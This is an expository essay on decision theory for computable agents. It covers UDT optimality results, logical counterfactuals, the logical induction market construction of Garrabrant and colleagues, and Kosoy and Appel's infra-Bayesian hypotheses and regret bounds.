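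A universe can also put one particular algorithm at a disadvantage. Suppose it computes which action a certain UDT agent would take in this universe, then gives a payoff of 1 for that action and 2 for any other. The UDT agent gets 1 whatever it does, while a program that always takes one fixed action, different from the agent's, gets 2. The payoff depends only on the action, so we can't dismiss the problem as one that rewards a program for its code.

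*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves a partial guarantee for UDT agents written in provability logic. It covers problems in which the logic can prove that the payoff depends only on the action. In these problems, a UDT agent does at least as well as a given rival of the same kind if the UDT agent's theory proves the rival's action and payoff. A UDT agent with a strong enough theory can therefore get 2 in the universe that punishes the weaker agent, but another universe punishes the stronger agent in the same way.

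The guarantee doesn't extend to predictors that rely on proofs. Suppose an agent can win one game only if PA proves that it takes action 1 there, and another only if PA proves that it takes action 2 there. An agent whose choices depend only on what PA proves can't win both. PA proves that if PA were inconsistent, every statement would have a proof, so the agent would act the same way in both games. Winning both would require PA to prove that the agent acts differently in them. PA would then prove its own consistency, which it can't do if it is consistent.

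A more basic complaint is that the oracle hides the problem of what "if I acted differently" means. A commenter on Slepnev's post noted that we could get much the same effect by replacing A with an equivalent program that S can't analyse, but we would first have to find every place in the world where A runs, which is a large part of the original problem. The 2011 rule prevents S from proving two different payoffs for the same action, but the one payoff S proves could still be wrong.

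*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a universe that exposes this weakness. Action 2 yields 5. Action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 otherwise. Since PA is consistent, action 1 should be worth 10. The agent takes action 1 only if PA proves that doing so yields 10. At level 0, where PA counts as inconsistent, every statement has a proof, so the agent takes action 1 and gets 0. At every higher level it takes action 2. PA therefore proves that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0, which is true only because the agent never takes action 1.

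With PA as its theory, the 2011 agent can make the same mistake. If step 1 checks action 1 first, the agent takes action 1 only at level 0, so PA proves that action 1 brings 0, and the agent gets 5. If step 1 checks action 2 first, the agent takes action 2 at level 0 and action 1 at level 1, where PA counts as consistent. PA then proves that action 1 brings 10, and the agent gets 10. The agent's choice depends on the order in which it checks its actions, even though the payoffs are the same. Adding the consistency of PA to the agent's axioms fixes this case, but the agent fails again if the payoff for action 1 depends on the consistency of the larger theory.

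## What can a computable agent guarantee when the world lies outside its hypotheses?

An agent that chooses by proof is stuck when the proofs it needs don't exist or are too long to find. Dai recognized in 2009 that such an agent would need a theory of uncertainty about mathematical facts. Logical induction, published in 2016, is one such theory, in the form of a program that gives every mathematical statement a probability and revises it as proofs come in. Infra-Bayesianism instead deals with uncertainty about the environment, using incomplete hypotheses like those Kosoy proposed for players who can't simulate their opponents.

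### A market in mathematical statements

Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about mathematics. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from 1 + 1 = 2, and a statement can't be less probable than one that implies it. An agent that obeyed the laws of probability would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, even before calculating it.

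Garrabrant and colleagues replace these laws with a weaker requirement, which they describe as a market. Each statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The program's probability for the statement is the price at which anyone may buy or sell the share that day. A separate program supplies the proofs. On day n, for example, it might list every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

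Each trader is also a program, and its running time on day n is limited by a fixed power of n. Each day it submits an order specifying how many shares of each statement it will buy or sell at any given prices, and these amounts must change continuously with the prices.

Many statements are still undecided on any given day, so a trader's holdings have no single value. We consider every way of assigning true or false to statements that agrees with the theorems listed so far and with the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Each assignment gives the holdings one possible value. A trader exploits the market if these possible values never fall below some fixed limit but have no upper limit over time. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no trader exploits it.

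For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever. A trader could buy one share a day, risk 50 cents a day until the proof appeared, and gain 50 cents a day from then on. Traders can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ, and the shares cost 20 and 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost $5 in total, and once the theorem is on the list they are worth at least $10, whichever statement is true.

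### How the program sets its prices

The program has to withstand infinitely many traders, so it merges them into one. It numbers the traders, and for trader k and each whole number b, it makes a copy that scales down its orders whenever they could bring its total loss above b dollars. It multiplies this copy's orders by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ and adds up the results for all copies. Only the first n traders take part on day n, which keeps the calculation finite. The merged trader can lose at most Σ b · 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ = 2 dollars. If any single trader could exploit the market, one of its copies could too. The merged trader would then also exploit the market, because the other copies can lose at most 2 dollars in total.

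The program then needs prices at which the merged trader can't make money. Consider the function that raises each price by the number of shares the merged trader would buy at the current prices, or lowers it by the number it would sell, stopping at $0 and $1. This function is continuous, so by Brouwer's theorem it has a fixed point, a set of prices it leaves unchanged. At those prices, the merged trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, and such trades never make money.

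Baigger showed that the fixed points of a computable function of this kind can all be uncomputable. The program therefore accepts any prices at which the merged trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n. Fractions close enough to a fixed point meet this condition, and the program can find some by trying all fractions in turn, because each day's orders concern only finitely many statements. The gains over all days add up to at most $1, so neither the merged trader nor any of the traders it combines exploits the market.

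Because traders' orders vary continuously with the price, the market can also price statements about itself. One example is "the price of this statement on day n is below 0.8". If the price were clearly below 0.8, the statement would be true and traders would buy. If the price were clearly above 0.8, the statement would be false and they would sell. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price on day n approaches 0.8 as n grows. Reflective oracles avoid a similar contradiction by answering at random. In the market, the price is a definite fraction and the statement is definitely true or false, but traders with continuous orders can't exploit the small difference between the price and 0.8.

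### Statements that no program decides

The price of every statement converges, since otherwise a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high. In the limit, theorems have price 1, refutable statements have price 0, and the prices together obey the laws of probability.

The price of a statement that the theory can't refute never falls to 0. If it did, a trader could buy one share at 50 cents or less, another at 25 cents or less, another at 12.5 cents or less, and so on. The trader would never spend more than $1 in total, but because the statement remains possible, the potential value of the shares would grow without limit.

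These results apply to the 215-state machine that searches ZF for a contradiction. Suppose the listed theorems are those of ZF, and ZF is sound. ZF proves neither that the machine halts nor that it runs forever, so the price of "this machine halts" converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. But for every computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "this machine halts within f(n) steps" approaches 0. Read as probabilities, the prices approach certainty that the machine will outlast any computable time limit, but not that it will run forever.

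The philosopher Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964 that confidence in a general claim should approach certainty as its instances accumulate. For a machine that never halts, ZF proves each statement of the form "the machine has not halted after n steps", so by Gaifman's proposal, confidence that it never halts should approach certainty. Sawin and Demski showed in 2013 that no program can approximate beliefs that have Gaifman's property, are coherent even in a weak sense, and avoid certainty about unproved statements. Logical induction lacks Gaifman's property because it has to be computable. Uncomputable beliefs can have all three properties.

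For programs that do halt, the prices can become accurate long before the proofs are found. Suppose a fast program writes out a new program each day, and every one of them eventually halts, though some take longer than the age of the universe. The price on day n of "the nth program halts" approaches $1, because otherwise a trader could keep profiting by buying these shares for less and waiting for the proofs. If no trader can predict distant digits of π, the price on day n of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

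### The relation to the universal prior

We can also use the market to predict data. We add symbols b₁, b₂, … that the theory's axioms don't constrain and use them to represent the bits of a sequence. The limiting price of "the first n bits are x" corresponds to M(x). Garrabrant and colleagues prove that there is a fixed C > 0 such that this price is greater than C · M(x) for every x, so the limiting prices dominate M.

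M doesn't dominate the limiting prices in return, as the sets A and B from the repeated prisoner's dilemma show. For every n, consider the statements "if program n halts on input n with output 0, then bₙ is 1" and "if it halts with any other output, then bₙ is 0". A program can list these statements, and they are consistent with the theory. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any such list the limiting prices give positive probability to all the statements being true together. The prices therefore give positive probability to the sequence of bits bₙ separating A from B.

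M gives probability zero to the set of sequences that separate A from B. Otherwise, a universal machine fed coin flips would print such a sequence with positive probability, and after some initial flips, this probability would exceed 2/3. A program could then simulate all continuations of those flips and output, for each n, whichever value of the nth bit first reached a probability above 1/3. For members of A and B, the wrong value always stays below 1/3, so the program would separate A from B, which no program can do.

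The same result applies to the visitors' box. Let bₙ be 1 if the box answers that program n halts. The statements "bₙ is 1 if and only if program n halts" together amount to the claim that the box is a halting oracle. They are consistent with the theory, so the limiting prices give positive probability to all of them together. The claim also connects the box's answers with everything else that depends on halting, such as the button that is disastrous to press if a certain program halts. Right answers that can be checked in the theory support the claim. An answer about the 215-state machine is weaker evidence, because the prices don't settle whether that machine halts.

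The limiting prices are only limit-computable. Hutter's argument about limit-computable priors also applies to them, so they don't dominate every limit-computable prior.

### No timetable

None of these results guarantees anything about a particular day. A market that meets the criterion still meets it if we change its prices on finitely many days, so the prices for the first billion days could all be zero.

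We also cannot compute how long to wait for a theorem's price to get close to 1. Suppose a program could compute, for any statement and any ε > 0, a day after which the statement's price stays above 1 − ε if the statement is a theorem. We could then search for a proof of the statement and, at the same time, for an ε and a day after the computed one on which the price is at most 1 − ε. A statement that isn't a theorem has a limiting price below 1, so the second search would succeed whenever the first failed. Together, the two searches would decide which statements are theorems, and no program can do this for a theory such as PA.

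Finding the prices by trying fractions one at a time is also extremely slow. Garrabrant and colleagues don't intend the method for practical use, and *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same work, calls it a partial solution.

A market also doesn't determine which statements are worth thinking about or which action to take, so it is not yet an agent. An agent that chose actions using the market's prices for statements about each action's consequences could be misled in the same way as agents that choose by proof, because the price of anything the theory proves converges to $1.

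### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

Kosoy developed infra-Bayesianism with Alex Appel. In an interview for the podcast AXRP, she traces the weakness of Bayesian agents to their hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a complete probability distribution that the agent can work with, so the agent gives probability 1 to the world being simple enough for it to compute. No evidence can change a probability of 1, even if the belief is false.

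An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a convex set of distributions, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. For example, a hypothesis about a coin flip could be that the probability of heads lies between 0.3 and 0.45. The agent rates each strategy by its lowest expected reward under any distribution in the set, and picks the strategy with the highest rating.

In Kosoy's example, the hypothesis covers only every second bit of a sequence. Suppose the hypothesis is that the even-numbered bits are always 0. The set contains every distribution that makes this certain, including those in which a halting oracle supplies the odd-numbered bits. In each of 1,000 rounds, the agent may bet one unit on the next bit at even odds or not bet. If it bets on 0 in the even rounds and skips the odd ones, it wins 500 units, half the maximum, wherever the odd bits come from. No strategy can guarantee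 more, because the odd bits might be fair coin flips, on which every bet has an expected gain of zero.

A Bayesian agent would average over the set and so give each odd-numbered bit a definite probability. If it always bet on the likelier bit, it could lose its entire 500-unit gain to a source that always produced the other one, as Dai's sequence does against M.

The agent doesn't have to start out knowing the rule for the even bits. Suppose it has 1,024 candidate rules, each a program that always finishes, and one of them is true. In each even round it bets with the majority of the rules that have made no mistake so far. Every lost bet eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so it loses at most ten bets, wins at least 490, and ends with at least 480 units. Its regret compared with an agent that knew the rule from the start is at most 20, and the odd bits don't affect this bound.

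### Updating a set of distributions

Like a Bayes-Savage agent, an infra-Bayesian agent can choose its whole strategy in advance, but updating its beliefs step by step is harder. If it takes the obvious approach and updates every distribution in its set by Bayes' rule, it may abandon its original strategy, as Kosoy explains in the AXRP interview.

In a well-known puzzle, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent wins. Otherwise the agent learns that it is not yellow and must bet on red or black. A plan to bet on black wins with probability 2/3, because it wins on all 60 black and yellow balls. A plan to bet on red wins with probability only 1/3 if there are no yellow balls. The agent therefore plans to bet on black.

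Now suppose the agent learns that the ball is not yellow and updates every distribution. The probability of black now lies between 0 and 2/3, and the probability of red between 1/3 and 1. Red has the better worst case, so the agent switches.

Kosoy and Appel solve this problem by having each updated distribution also record how probable the evidence was and how much the agent's strategy would have earned if the evidence had been different. If the urn holds few black balls, the agent is less likely to win with black now, but it was more likely to draw a yellow ball, which would also have won. The two effects cancel, so betting on black is still worth 2/3 and the agent keeps to its plan.

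### Predictors as an unknown part of the world

Kosoy regards Newcomb's problem as another case of a world outside the agent's hypotheses, since an agent can't fully predict something that predicts it. An infra-Bayesian agent can leave the predictor's forecast unspecified, but if it then simply chooses the action with the best worst case, it wrongly takes both boxes. It would get nothing from taking box 2 alone if the predictor had expected it to take both, whereas taking both guarantees at least $1,000.

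Kosoy and Appel add a rule by which the hypothesis assigns an infinite reward to any case in which the forecast is wrong, so such a case is never the worst one. The worst case is therefore a correct forecast, which yields $1,000,000 if the agent takes box 2 alone and $1,000 if it takes both boxes. The agent takes box 2 alone, without a halting oracle and without proving anything about its own code.

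In the interview, Kosoy says the framework solves such problems, or at least a very large class of them. Its solution to Newcomb's problem is sound, but it depends mostly on the hypothesis, which has to include a rule that wrong forecasts don't count. Without this rule, the agent would take both boxes.

### Regret bounds from 2024 to 2026

The agent could easily learn the rules about even bits because it saw every bit, whether or not it had bet. In a bandit problem, the agent repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and sees only the outcome of its choice. In the robust version, each arm has a convex set of possible distributions, and Nature may pick a different member of the set in every round, even by an uncomputable rule.

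The agent doesn't know the sets, only a class of hypotheses about them. Its regret is how far its total reward falls short of the worst-case value, which is the most that an agent could guarantee if it knew the true sets. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Kosoy proved regret bounds for certain classes in which, roughly speaking, the sets depend linearly on the unknown quantities. For these classes, the regret after N rounds grows no faster than about √N, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero at least about as fast as 1/√N.

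Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extend the theory to more general decisions and let nature react to everything that has happened so far. Their upper and lower bounds don't match exactly, but they are close enough to determine for which classes the regret can grow more slowly than N by a factor of some power of N. They apply the theory to robust linear bandits and to tasks with finitely many states, where the agent repeats each task from the beginning.

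A hypothesis for such tasks can contain very little. In one of their examples, it recommends one action in each state and makes no claim about the others. Its only claim is that the reward for the recommended action, plus a number attached to the next state, will average at least a certain amount. Suppose a task has two steps, and the claimed minimum for the first is 0.8. For the second, the claimed minimum is at least the number attached to the state the agent has reached. If these claims are true, an agent that follows the recommendations earns at least 0.8 in total on average. The hypothesis doesn't have to predict which state will follow.

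*Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025) studies prediction without actions. The learner may name several possible labels for the next item. Its answer is right if it includes the actual label and no label that the true hypothesis rules out. In the bit example, the right answer is "0" for an even bit and "0 or 1" for an odd one. Up to logarithmic factors, the best achievable number of mistakes over N items is constant, proportional to √N, or proportional to N, depending on the class of hypotheses.

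*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) also measures regret against the worst-case value, and compares this with smoothed online learning, where an opponent may choose any distribution that isn't too concentrated. There, the learner knows the set of permitted distributions in advance, but has to do almost as well as the best hypothesis in hindsight. A robust bandit has to learn its set, but its target, the worst-case value, is easier to reach. For example, if all the odd bits turned out to be 1, the best strategy in hindsight would win 1,000 units, whereas the worst-case value would still be 500.

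### When worst-case choice is too cautious

Competing with the worst case is easier partly because it is a weaker requirement. An agent whose only hypothesis concerns the even bits will never bet on the odd bits, even after a million odd bits in a row have been 1. To bet on them, it needs another hypothesis that covers them.

Worst-case choice can also give up a large possible gain to avoid a tiny loss. Suppose one option guarantees a reward of 0.5 and another gives between 0.49 and 1. The agent takes the first, although the second would give at most 0.01 less and may give 0.5 more. Kosoy's rule for players who face opponents they can't model is to minimise the greatest possible regret, which would favour the second option.

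An agent that judges plans by their worst case may still take risks. If it has several hypotheses, it rates a plan by adding up the worst-case rewards under each, weighted by prior probability. Suppose it gives 0.001 to the rule that the even bits are 0, and 0.999 to a hypothesis that allows any bits. It could bet one unit on 0 in each even round and stop for good after its first loss. Over 10,000 rounds, this plan wins 5,000 units if the rule is true and loses at most one if it isn't. Its rating is 0.001 · 5,000 − 0.999 · 1, or about 4, while never betting has a rating of 0. The agent will therefore bet, although it thinks the rule is very probably false.

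### A partial hypothesis must still be true

Infra-Bayesianism weakens but doesn't remove the assumption that the agent has a true hypothesis. If a single even-numbered bit is 1, the world lies outside the hypothesis that all even-numbered bits are 0. The agent with 1,024 rules would discard this rule at the first exception and might have no rules left, even if the rule held in all other rounds.

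A weaker hypothesis is that at most five of the 500 even bits are 1. If it is true, an agent that always bets on 0 in the even rounds is guaranteed to end with at least 490 units. If the hypothesis allowed 100 exceptions, the guarantee would fall to 300, and if it allowed 250, the agent would have no reason to bet. The more exceptions a hypothesis allows, the more likely it is to be true and the less it guarantees.

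Even if one of an agent's hypotheses is true, the agent may be unable to learn which one. Kosoy says in the interview that if the world lies in one of the agent's sets, the agent will learn this and exploit it. That requires the agent to be able to try again after a wrong choice, which it can't do in the earlier example with two doors, where its first choice is permanent. The bounds for robust bandits and repeated tasks avoid this problem because every round or repetition starts afresh.

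The logical induction criterion doesn't require any hypothesis about the world to be true. Garrabrant and colleagues assume that a program produces the list of theorems, but their pricing method uses only the entries that have arrived so far. The method would therefore still work, and its prices would still converge, if an uncomputable source added observations day by day, provided no entries contradicted each other. The proof that prices reflect theorems before they appear on the list doesn't directly apply, because it uses a trader that can rerun the program behind the list. Exponential weights similarly guarantee low regret against any source of payoffs, but only compared with the strategies on the agent's list.

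### The cost of computing the worst case

Finding the worst distribution in a set can be far harder than averaging over a few hypotheses. A distribution over sequences of 1,000 bits gives a probability to each of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences, or about 10³⁰¹. A program can't search a set of such distributions unless the set has a structure that simplifies the search. In the game with the even bits, we could find the worst case by a short argument because the rule applies to each round separately.

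Appel and Kosoy's bounds cover the number of rounds an agent needs to learn, but not the computing time each round takes. An agent could therefore have low regret in theory and still be too slow to act. The 2026 article on tractability addresses this problem for robust bandits. The problem is more basic for logical induction, because no program can compute how many days of calculation will bring a given theorem's price close to 1.
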